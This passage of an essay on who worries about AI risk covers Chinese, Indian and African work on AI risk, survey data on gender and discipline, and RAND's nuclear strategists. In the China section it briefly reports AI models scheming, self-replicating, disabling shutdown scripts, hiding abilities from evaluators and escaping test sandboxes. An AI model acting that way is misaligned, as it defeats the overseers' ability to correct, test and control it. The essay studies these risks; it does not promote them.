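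Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk describes how the sort of harms that AI ethics researchers study could add up to an existential risk. Closer contact between AI ethics and AI safety might have produced such an account earlier. Few people in AI ethics had considered that possibility, and most people in AI safety hadn't studied the harms closely enough to judge it.

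## AI risk work in China, India and Africa

Most people on both sides of the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics had studied or worked in the United States, Britain or Canada. If those places and their networks shaped which dangers people put first, researchers elsewhere should have started with different dangers. China is the most useful test of this because its scientists and regulators have written a good deal about losing control of AI, under a political system very different from California's.

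### Who works on AI risk in China

In China, AI risk work began among senior scientists. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Sheehan (2024) reports in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that public statements followed from about 2020. In 2021 Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who had led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, was raising similar concerns in his talks.

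Gao was in his mid-sixties and Yao in his seventies. Like Hinton and Bengio, they were older, established researchers who had far more to lose by sounding foolish than a student on LessWrong. Their background in computer science may still have mattered.

Tsinghua and other Chinese universities research AI safety, as does the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, advises on AI safety and reports on the field in English. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced systems and identified 11 research groups that had written a substantial share of them.

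Regulators took up the subject later. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees TC260, the standards committee that writes the national AI safety frameworks. In February 2025, leading institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes it as a loose network without a secretariat. Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China abroad, and that it showed few signs of testing models itself.

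### What the Chinese frameworks contain

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks. The last is that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. It comes directly after the risk that AI will upset the "traditional social order" by changing views on employment, fertility and education.

TC260 revised the framework in September 2025. Two months earlier, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of the most capable models. The table compares TC260's original and revised versions with the Frontier framework, for which it lists the areas the laboratory tested.

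| Danger | National framework, 2024 | National framework, 2025 | Frontier framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI gains resources, copies itself and seeks power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence; proposes "circuit breakers" | Uncontrolled AI research, scheming, self-replication, collusion between AIs |
| Misuse | Crime, cyberattacks, help for non-experts with weapons of mass destruction | Adds terrorists retrieving weapons knowledge and criminals retraining open models | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
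| Social and political stability | Threats to "ideological security", cognitive warfare, changes to the social order | Adds falling demand for labour and a loss of independent learning | Persuasion and manipulation |

The framework in Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) would look familiar to an AI safety researcher in London. The lab measured models against yellow lines, which are early warnings, and red lines, which mark intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and a few reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for self-replication or scheming. The lab tested seven areas, none of which covered jobs or politically sensitive content.

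Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judge that control over political content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. Neither national framework is binding, so a risk can appear in one without anyone having to do much about it.

The 2025 national framework draws on both families of threat model. It includes a sudden leap in intelligence, which The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) singles out as new and which is close to a fast takeoff. It also states that "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished", the starting point of Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. They conclude that a state that relies less on its people's labor will care less about what its people want. A committee that answers to the Chinese government had an obvious reason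 not to draw that conclusion.

The 2024 version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* covered the risk of losing control of AI in a single sentence about the future. The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement and raises the question of whether its speed and direction will escape human control. The framework also draws on industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real systems.

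Chinese institutions still disagree about how urgent AI risk is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that general AI might escape control but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a graver warning that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for AI development to slow. Two months earlier, the foreign ministry had dismissed an American proposal to slow it as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

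### Whether the idea travelled

The evidence mostly suggests that Chinese scientists reached the loss-of-control scenario through contact with Oxford or California. Had they reached it independently, that would be strong evidence that the scenario does not depend on the people who first promoted it. Gao and his co-authors describe an AI that improves itself until an "intelligence explosion" carries it far beyond human ability. They write that without enough countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The first phrase is I. J. Good's, and the second closely resembles a chapter title in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, "Is the default outcome doom?". A Chinese translation of that book had been on sale since 2015.

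Chinese work on AI risk also had many personal connections to the West. Yao had spent thirty years at American universities. In October 2023 he and Xue Lan, a leading Chinese scholar of technology policy, wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with Hinton, Bengio and others. That month Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists attended the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings with Western colleagues. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, had been a policy affiliate of the Future of Humanity Institute's governance programme, and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Singer and colleagues see the Chinese association as an example of "international-borne ideas" spreading into a different political system.

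Western writing on AI risk reached Chinese readers without any meetings. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that Western essays on transformative AI remain freely accessible in China and that large technology and finance outlets cover them. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, also from AI Frontiers, reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations build on methods from abroad.

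Foreign money probably mattered much less in China than in Oxford. It did help pay for meetings, since FAR.AI, the Californian research group that organised the first dialogue, has had grants from Open Philanthropy. But the Chinese state funds most of the universities and laboratories that do the research, and since 2017 a law on foreign non-profits has made it hard for Chinese groups to accept money from abroad. Foreign funding does not explain why Gao or Yao became interested in AI risk.

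Parts of the Chinese discussion seem to be home-grown. For years Party leaders had called for AI to be "controllable", although Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for oversight of AI safety in a passage on public security that also covered disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, uses Chernobyl as the model for an AI catastrophe in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (roughly, "from two-stage control to four-stage avoidance", 2025). A nuclear accident caused by a failing institution suggests different remedies from a machine with its own plans. Weng starts from "bottom-line thinking", the Party's term for preparing for the worst case, and worries about harms that pass to later generations, such as energy use and the breakdown of social ties.

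Chinese concern about AI "loss of control" seems to combine a borrowed idea with an older habit of thought. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by researchers at Tsinghua CISS, found no established definition of the phrase as applied to AI in Chinese writing, although government documents already used it. The ruling party has always valued control, so it had its own reasons to find the phrase alarming. As Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's. This fits Douglas and Wildavsky's theory that people single out the dangers that threaten their preferred way of life. In a commentary quoted in China Daily, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory described the 2025 framework as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival together.

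Yao and Hinton should not count as two independent witnesses when they sign the same warning. Their agreement still carries some weight, because Yao was well qualified to find a mistake in the argument and had no stake in Yudkowsky's institute. Officials now also have evidence from incidents, which might have worried even a regulator who had never heard of Bostrom. The Straits Times reports that in 2026 escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face, and that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, got around a British testing sandbox.

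### What English-language sources leave out

English-language accounts probably exaggerate how closely Chinese researchers work with Western groups, because the Chinese experts foreigners meet are often those whose job is international outreach. Concordia AI, one of the main English sources on the field, also takes part in it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements that suggest Beijing wants to cooperate, so it is a poor guide to how common they are. Translation is also a problem because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A speech about *anquan* may concern rogue AI, hackers or forbidden political content.

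This bias may also make the case for transmission over independent origin look stronger than it is, because someone in Chengdu who worked out the loss-of-control argument alone and published it only in Chinese would be unlikely to appear in any of these accounts. China also seems to have no equivalent of Scott Alexander's surveys of LessWrong readers, which would show who joined and what they believed beforehand. Surveys of AI researchers record some regional differences, but few respondents work on catastrophic risk.

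### India

India has a very large number of young men with computing degrees, many of whom read English, but it has not produced a large movement concerned with superintelligence. The best-known research there on AI's dangers is about other risks. This suggests that such a background is not enough to make people fear superintelligence.

*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google Research, draws on interviews with 36 scholars, activists and other experts on India. It concludes that standard ways of making software fair are based on American conditions. Engineers test for bias by race and sex, but caste and religion may matter more in India, and a surname can reveal both. Engineers also tend to assume that each phone has one user, but in many Indian households women share a phone with relatives, so the data mixes several people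 together. About half the population was not online. On apps for reporting unsafe streets, middle-class users tended to mark slums and the areas where Muslims and Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system, lived, which could send more police there. Correcting the software would solve only part of the problem, because the people it harmed often had no practical way to complain.

Sambasivan and colleagues did not ask their interviewees to weigh these harms against extinction, so the study shows what the interviewees worked on but not what they thought of superintelligence. Algorithmic fairness was also an imported subject. Research on it took shape largely in the United States, and Sambasivan and colleagues worked for an American company, though they changed the theory a great deal to fit India. Indian programmers who feared superintelligence may have moved to California or joined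 English-language forums. If so, India lacked a local forum and employers more than it lacked people open to the idea, which favours the explanation based on networks and money.

The Indian government showed its priorities at the summit it held in New Delhi in February 2026. The series had begun in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, but India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around "people, planet and progress". One of the seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI, and the rest covered skills, inclusion, science, resilience, economic development and wider access to computing power. The government chose this focus partly because it wanted investment. Its national AI guidelines of November 2025 mention loss of control but include the principle "innovation over restraint".

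### Africa

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist born in Ethiopia and working in Ireland, made one of the most influential arguments about AI in Africa. *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) compares technology companies with colonial powers. Colonisers took control by political force, while the companies gain it by owning the digital infrastructure and the data that passes through it. One example is Facebook's project to map where Africans live, which the company presented as humanitarian aid, though it decided what to record and kept the expertise. Birhane argues that African governments and firms then come to depend on imported systems that reflect other people's priorities, and local products struggle to compete.

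This is a systemic threat model, and as in *Gradual Disempowerment*, nobody has to intend the result. But Birhane described a loss of power that she believed was already happening to particular countries and did not depend on AI becoming more capable. Someone who starts from the history of colonial rule has little reason to think that an outside power taking control would be a new kind of event or would require a superintelligence.

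Workers in Africa also did some of the work that makes chatbots safer. *Time* reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could train its systems to avoid it. For those workers, AI safety mainly concerned their own pay and mental health.

African researchers have chosen different subjects. Members of Masakhane, a volunteer network, build translation tools for African languages that large companies had neglected. The ILINA Program in Nairobi and AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town work on catastrophic risks from AI. Both started in the 2020s, when the international field already offered courses, fellowships and grants, which suggests that concern about these risks can develop almost anywhere once such support is available. Both groups are small, and nobody has surveyed their members. Africa has 54 countries,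 and neither these groups nor Birhane can represent what Africans who study AI fear most.

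## What surveys show about gender, age, region and discipline

Effective altruists, alignment researchers and the wider AI profession have answered many surveys, unlike the African groups. A survey can compare men with women, or older people with younger ones, within one community whose members read much the same things and apply for the same jobs. This tests the demographic explanation more directly than comparing California with China, which differ in too many ways at once.

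### How unusual the sex ratio is

In early 2024 AE Studio, a software company with an alignment research team, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible reply. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports almost nine men for every woman among the respondents, most of whom were under 30.

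Machine learning as a whole is about as male. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 92% of the conference authors who responded were men, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports 91% for a similar survey in 2019. Later samples are a little more mixed, with men making up 85% of respondents in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) and 81% in the largest survey so far, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026).

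| Group | Published | Respondents | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning authors | 2017 | 406 | 92% |
| Machine-learning authors | 2022 | about 300 | 91% |
| Alignment researchers | 2024 | about 125 | about 90% |
| AI researchers | 2025 | 502 | 85% |
| Authors of AI papers | 2026 | 4,260 | 81% |

Alignment researchers come largely from computing, which accounts for their sex ratio. The ratio cannot explain why they fear superintelligence more than their colleagues do, because AI research as a whole was also almost entirely male in 2008, when most AI researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky about the danger.

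Voluntary surveys can exaggerate the gender imbalance. In the 2017 paper, women were 5.4% of the authors who replied and 10% of a random sample of those who did not. In the 2019 survey, the two shares were almost the same.

Newer entrants to AI safety are less predominantly male. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS, a programme that pairs trainee researchers with experienced mentors, had 12 men for every woman among its mentors. The ratio was 4.6 to 1 among applicants and 4 to 1 among accepted trainees. Since the trainees were no more male than the applicants, most of the imbalance in that round must have arisen before anyone applied. Among applicants for the following summer, the ratio fell to 2.6 to 1.

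Region distinguishes the early AI risk groups from machine learning better than sex does. Most of LessWrong's early respondents lived in a few English-speaking countries, whereas only a quarter of the machine-learning authors in the 2017 paper had taken their first degree in North America, and 31% in Asia. But many researchers have left the region they come from. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 49% of the researchers came from Asia and only 18% lived there, while 15% came from North America and 45% lived there. Someone who studied in Shanghai and then spent ten years in San Francisco may have adopted many of the views about AI that are common in San Francisco.

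### Effective altruists, 2022 and 2024

The best data on how members' traits relate to their priorities comes from the regular surveys of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In November and December 2022, about 3,000 people rated how much priority various causes should get, from 1 (no resources) to 5 (top priority). Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey*, averaged each person's ratings for what effective altruists call longtermist causes, which people value mostly for their effect on the far future, such as AI risk, biosecurity and nuclear war. They then subtracted the person's average rating for present-day causes, such as global poverty and mental health. Someone who averaged 4 on the longtermist causes and 3 on the present-day ones would score 1.

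Elsey and Moss used multiple regression, which estimates how this score varies with one trait while holding the others constant. Men leaned more towards longtermist causes than other respondents, white respondents leaned slightly more, and older respondents leaned substantially less. Engagement with the movement was most strongly associated with the score. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their top rating only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a present-day one. Among the less engaged, the figures were 26% and 31%.

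People reach the top of the engagement scale by helping to lead a group or working for an effective altruist organisation. If many of those organisations work on AI, someone who already worries about AI has a better chance of being hired, and so of counting as highly engaged, than someone who cares most about mental health. The association between engagement and concern about AI could therefore reflect hiring as well as socialisation within the movement.

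The survey may also help explain why men leaned towards longtermist causes. Men were more likely to say that they were comfortable backing projects with a low chance of a very large effect, and that most of the future's value would come from digital minds. People who held these views tended to rate AI risk higher, but the views were much less closely related to their ratings of biosecurity or nuclear security. So the men, like the men on LessWrong, seem to have been more willing to take speculative ideas seriously, rather than more worried about catastrophe in general. This willingness didn't extend to every speculative idea, since men were less inclined than others to think that ants might feel pain.

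In 2024 the survey drew 2,078 respondents, of whom 69% were men, 26% were women and 75% were white. Their average age was 32. AI risk and global health now shared first place, with 35% calling AI a top priority and 30% saying the same of global health. This time respondents were also asked to divide the movement's resources between causes. Highly engaged respondents gave 39% to longtermist causes, and less engaged respondents 30%. Being a man made only a marginal difference to the allocation, but because the question had changed, this does not show that the gap between men and women had shrunk.

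Changes in the movement's membership make a simple demographic explanation harder to defend. In 2015, 74% of respondents were men and the average age was 28. In 2017, the earliest year with comparable figures on ethnicity, 89% were white. If young white men had been moving the movement towards AI, changes in membership since then should have shifted it slightly the other way. Instead, AI's average rating rose steadily over the period. The demographic differences were probably too small to offset other influences, including rapid progress in AI and a great deal of new money for work on its risks.

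Closer analysis of the 2024 data showed that differences in priorities between US residents and everyone else came mostly from a few other countries, such as India and the Philippines, whose respondents departed from the general trend. The 2022 results had also appeared to show that living in the United States affected people's priorities. Comparing only these two groups reveals little about regional differences, and the organisers dropped the comparison.

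Like LessWrong's questionnaires, these surveys also put every AI threat model under a single heading.

In AE Studio's parallel survey, about 250 active effective altruists considered global health and animal welfare more promising than AI risk, but expected the rest of the community to put AI first. Elsey and Moss had found that highly engaged respondents did put AI first. The two surveys recruited differently, and considering a cause promising is not the same as thinking it deserves the most resources. Still, AE Studio noticed that actual funding matched what its respondents expected others to think better than it matched their own views. Donors may have influenced the movement's reputation more than its members' opinions did.

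### Men and women within AI safety

The women in AE Studio's alignment sample were slightly less likely than the men to see alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were more likely to want other disciplines involved and slightly less likely to think an alignment researcher needs a background in computing, mathematics, physics or engineering.

With nine men for every woman, a sample of 125 contains only 12 or 13 women, so one woman changing her answer would move the women's result by about eight percentage points. The question is also more about solutions than dangers. Someone who believes that one superintelligence will soon overpower everyone could conclude that the only hope is to build one that people can live with.

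A larger sample comes from MATS, where 719 applicants gave their gender and ticked the kinds of research that interested them. Interest in interpretability, which is work on explaining what happens inside a model, skewed most towards men. Interest in AI governance skewed most towards women, and interest in cooperative AI, which includes work on how AI systems interact, also skewed towards women. These skews compare what each sex chose, so they don't simply reflect the larger number of men who applied.

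MATS suggests that men and women differ in their interest in governance and cooperative AI because applicants choose subjects close to what they studied. By its rough figures, software engineering and physics are about 80% male, while the humanities are about 60% female. The difference could also reflect a connection between gender and threat model, since both subjects are natural places to study dangers that involve many actors, but MATS's explanation is simpler. Separating gender from discipline would require comparing men and women with the same degree. Governance also includes work on dangers from a single actor, such as a treaty to stop one laboratory from building a superintelligence, so an interest in it doesn't show which threat model a person holds.

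### What worries AI researchers

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London sent a survey to almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers. About 7.6% responded, and the final sample was 4,260. The researchers asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" without offering a list of catastrophes to choose from. They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, placing each answer in up to three.

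| Worry | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues take the 3% figure for existential risk as a corrective to the field of AI safety. It shows that few researchers put the subject first, but not that the rest think extinction impossible. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median estimate of about 5% for human extinction from AI in most of the groups it compares. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for such a probability treats researchers as forecasters and leaves no room for other ways of seeing the problem. Both results could be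 right, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about fake news, which already exists.

Eight percent of women named bias, compared with 4% of men. The difference fits standpoint theory, but more than nine in ten women gave some other answer.

Researchers' beliefs about the technology made a larger difference. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth of ability, was inevitable. Around 5% of this group mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were far more likely to complain about hype, while those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Belief in powerful AI seems necessary for both hoping for it and fearing it, much as it was among the Extropians.

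In the AI Impacts survey, researchers whose first degree was from Asia gave a median extinction estimate of 10%, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. But the Asian group was more optimistic on a separate question about the overall outcome. Its median probability for an "extremely good" outcome was 15%, compared with 10% for the North American group, and both gave 5% to an "extremely bad" one. People often answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% without much change in opinion. Still, the results don't support the idea that only people educated in English-speaking countries fear extinction.

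The median extinction estimate was 5% both in industry and in universities. It was 9% among those who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the arguments may have persuaded people, or people who were already worried may have spent more time thinking about them.

Discipline had its clearest effect in Field's small survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses. About two thirds came from academics, 16% from people in industry and only 9% from AI safety researchers. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

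| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The three groups gave similar answers on whether AIs will try to preserve themselves, which is part of the standard argument for a takeover, but disagreed widely on whether people could still switch them off. Respondents outside the safety field therefore seem to have been more doubtful that such drives would matter than that AIs would acquire them.

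Field sees two outlooks in the answers, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. He suspects that sceptics do not know the safety literature, since 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence". But the correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Most of the safety researchers also came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk that funded the study, so they were not a random sample of people who had read the arguments.

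At least one respondent thought the choice between tool and agent was incomplete. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, this person named the idea that the risk comes from a rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

### A more mixed panel

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) included such structural harms in its list of risks from the start. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and read one another's anonymous reasons in between. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part; 68% were men and 26% were women. Among those with a recorded region, 43% were from North America, 36% from Europe, 8% from Asia and 1% from Africa.

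The experts assessed 24 risks over the next five years, assuming that governments and companies took no new precautions. They rated severity from 1 to 5. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than extinction.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
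| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The top five risks, which are practically tied, include the systemic dangers of competition and concentrated power, as well as bioweapons and AI systems capable of deception. AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes missed the top five, although the experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, roughly the same as competition. They expected cost-effective precautions to reduce the risk from competition to 7%, but the risk from concentrated power only to 11%. One expert argued that the companies building AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits.

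The panel had far more women, lawyers and policy specialists than the early AI risk groups had, but the published ratings don't show whether this explains the results. Saeri and colleagues report the ratings only in aggregate, so readers can't tell whether the women on the panel feared concentrated power more than the men did. The experts also rated only risks they said they knew about, so partly different people assessed each one. And an expert who rates competition as severe may be thinking of a race between companies that ends with one of them building a superintelligence that kills everyone, or of a different kind of harm.

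### The white male effect

Research on risk has found for decades that men worry less than women about dangerous technology, the opposite of what one would expect if sex mattered in the way critics of AI safety suggest. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a survey in which about 1,500 Americans rated the risk of hazards ranging from nuclear waste to cigarettes. White men gave lower ratings than white women and non-white people of either sex. Non-white men and non-white women hardly differed, so biology was an unlikely explanation.

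Most of the gap came from roughly 30% of the white men, who rated nearly everything as a low risk. They were richer, better educated and more conservative than other respondents, and they trusted experts and authorities more. In 2007 the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues built on the theory of Douglas and Wildavsky to explain this, arguing that white men who value hierarchy and individual enterprise play down dangers when regulating them would threaten their own standing.

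Surveys on AI show a similar gap. When the Future of Humanity Institute's governance team polled 2,000 Americans in 2018, 47% of men and 35% of women supported developing AI. When the Pew Research Center polled Americans in 2024, about a fifth of men and an eighth of women expected AI to be good for the country over the next twenty years. Among the AI experts Pew surveyed, the gap was wider, with roughly six in ten men and just over a third of women expecting this. These results give no reason to expect a group of men to be unusually alarmed about AI, although the questions concerned AI in general, and someone can be enthusiastic about AI and still fear extinction.

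Surveys of AI researchers show a similar pattern. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that male machine-learning researchers rated AI governance problems 0.28 points less important than their colleagues did. Ratings differed little by where researchers had taken their first degree. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of natural language processing researchers, members of under-represented minorities were more likely to agree that AI could cause a catastrophe this century. But no demographic trait correlated strongly with any answer in that survey, and opinions varied more within each group than between groups.

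Being male therefore does not explain why a community that is 90% male is alarmed. Part of the explanation may be that the men who produce the white male effect, by rating risks as low, did not join. AE Studio found only four self-described conservatives among its roughly 125 alignment researchers, while about 55% called themselves progressive to some extent. The researchers also scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions. Alignment work may attract men who have less faith in authority and worry more readily. This only partly fits Kahan's theory, because alignment researchers also valued individual liberty more than effective altruists did, and individualism was one of the traits Kahan associated with dismissing risks.

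### Takeoff, selection and socialisation

In these surveys, men rate longtermist causes somewhat higher than women do, and women more often name bias. None of the comparisons by sex, age or region is about takeoff, so they don't show whether young men are more likely than older women to expect an AI to go from human-level to superhuman in weeks. They also don't show how different groups divide the danger between one AI and many. The 2021 survey of AI safety researchers separated the scenarios, but the group difference Scott Alexander reported from it was a slight one between professions. None of this work directly tests the central claim that the make-up of the early groups led them to the lone superintelligence scenario.

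Almost all of the surveys are also cross-sectional, meaning that they record each person's views only once. Even with better questions, they could not show whether a community persuaded its members or lost the ones who disagreed. Suppose 1,000 people join a forum and half of them fear AI. If nobody's opinion changes, but 400 of the 500 who fear AI stay and only 100 of the 500 doubters do, then 80% of the remaining members fear AI five years later. If everybody stays and the forum persuades 300 of the doubters, the figure is also 80%. A survey in the fifth year cannot distinguish the two cases, and comparing veterans with newcomers does not help, because 80% of veterans and 50% of newcomers fear AI in both. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

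The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) has the same problem on a small scale. The 98 students who had taken a class on AI were more likely than the 175 who had not to agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The class may have made them more worried, or students who were already worried may have been more likely to take it.

*Forecasting AI Progress* included a panel of researchers who had answered an earlier survey, but they were machine-learning researchers in general rather than members of an AI risk community. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, so that any difference afterwards would have been an effect of the reading. The passages included a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary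 news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but Field could not establish that the passages had any effect, and only 87 people reached that stage. This is some evidence against the idea that a single good essay converts people, but much weaker evidence about socialisation, since reading a text for five minutes is very different from spending two years among friends who believe it.

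In a follow-up to the effective altruism survey of about 600 people a year later, 57% thought they would probably have become involved even if the movement had not been working on the causes that interested them most, and 32% thought they probably would not have. Most said the movement's general ideas had mattered more to them than any particular cause. If their memories are accurate, the cause itself was part of the attraction for about a third, but many people joined for the philosophy and settled on a cause later, so socialisation may have had considerable influence on their choice.

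## Nuclear weapons: strategists, accident researchers and Women Strike for Peace

Groups with different training and employers dealt with the same American nuclear arsenal. Some feared a calculated Soviet attack, some an accident, and some the fallout that weapons tests were already putting into children's milk. This history comes closer than surveys can to showing what AI risk groups would have feared if people in other professions had founded them.

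### RAND and the rational opponent

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, began in 1946 as an Air Force project to keep scientists working on military problems after the war. It became independent in 1948 but continued to work under contract to the Air Force. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* describes its Cold War staff as "mostly men". RAND first hired engineers, mathematicians and physicists. It added economists and social scientists because John Williams, who led the mathematics division, thought it needed them to apply game theory to real conflicts. The physicists tended to look down on the newcomers.

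Game theory studies how to choose well when the result also depends on other people's choices. In its best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each will serve less time by informing on the other, whatever the other does. So both inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. The game also describes an arms race if informing is replaced with building bombs. In the game, players act only on purpose, so it leaves out mistakes.

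Albert Wohlstetter had trained in mathematical logic and worked with RAND's economists. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), which *Foreign Affairs* published the following January, he disputed the common belief that nuclear weapons had made a major war almost impossible. He argued that a country's weapons deter an attack only if enough of them would still work after the enemy struck first. He listed six things the force must be able to do: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the first strike, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the air defences, and destroy its targets despite any shelters.

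Wohlstetter gave no odds for each hurdle, but a simple calculation shows why their number matters. If a country has 100 bombers and half of them get over each of the last five hurdles, 50 survive the attack, 25 of those receive the order, and only about three destroy their targets. The costs also favoured the attacker. A squadron of heavy bombers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and a single $16 million missile might destroy it on the ground.

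He then asked what a sensible Soviet planner would do. He complained that many Western writers relied on "Western-preferred Soviet strategies", in which the enemy gave plenty of warning. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. If its leaders expected a disastrous defeat in a smaller war, or an American attack, they might decide that striking first was the lesser risk.

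Scientific training did not always lead to this fear. Wohlstetter's opponents included P. M. S. Blackett, a Nobel prize-winning physicist who had helped to found operational research, the wartime science of military tactics from which RAND grew. But Blackett had to rely on public information, while a job at RAND gave people access to secret facts as well as a way of thinking. In 1956 he doubted that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for a long-range missile. Wohlstetter replied that this had already been possible, though secret, when Blackett wrote.

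RAND's client was the Air Force, which stood to gain from a call for better-protected bombers and missiles. But Wohlstetter criticised the government's plan to station missiles in Europe, so he was not simply telling officials what they wanted to hear. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few intercontinental missiles, far fewer than many American analysts had feared.

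### A sociologist at RAND

Three weeks before the date on Wohlstetter's essay, RAND issued the memorandum *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*. Wellerstein and Kelly (2018), in a catalogue of documents on nuclear command, call it a key document in the history of American nuclear safety. Fred Iklé, a Swiss-born sociologist, led the study and worked with a psychiatrist, Gerald Aronson, and a statistician, Albert Madansky. According to Plunkett Lake Press' *Fred Charles Iklé*, he had done his doctoral research in Dresden and Nagasaki, both devastated by bombing.

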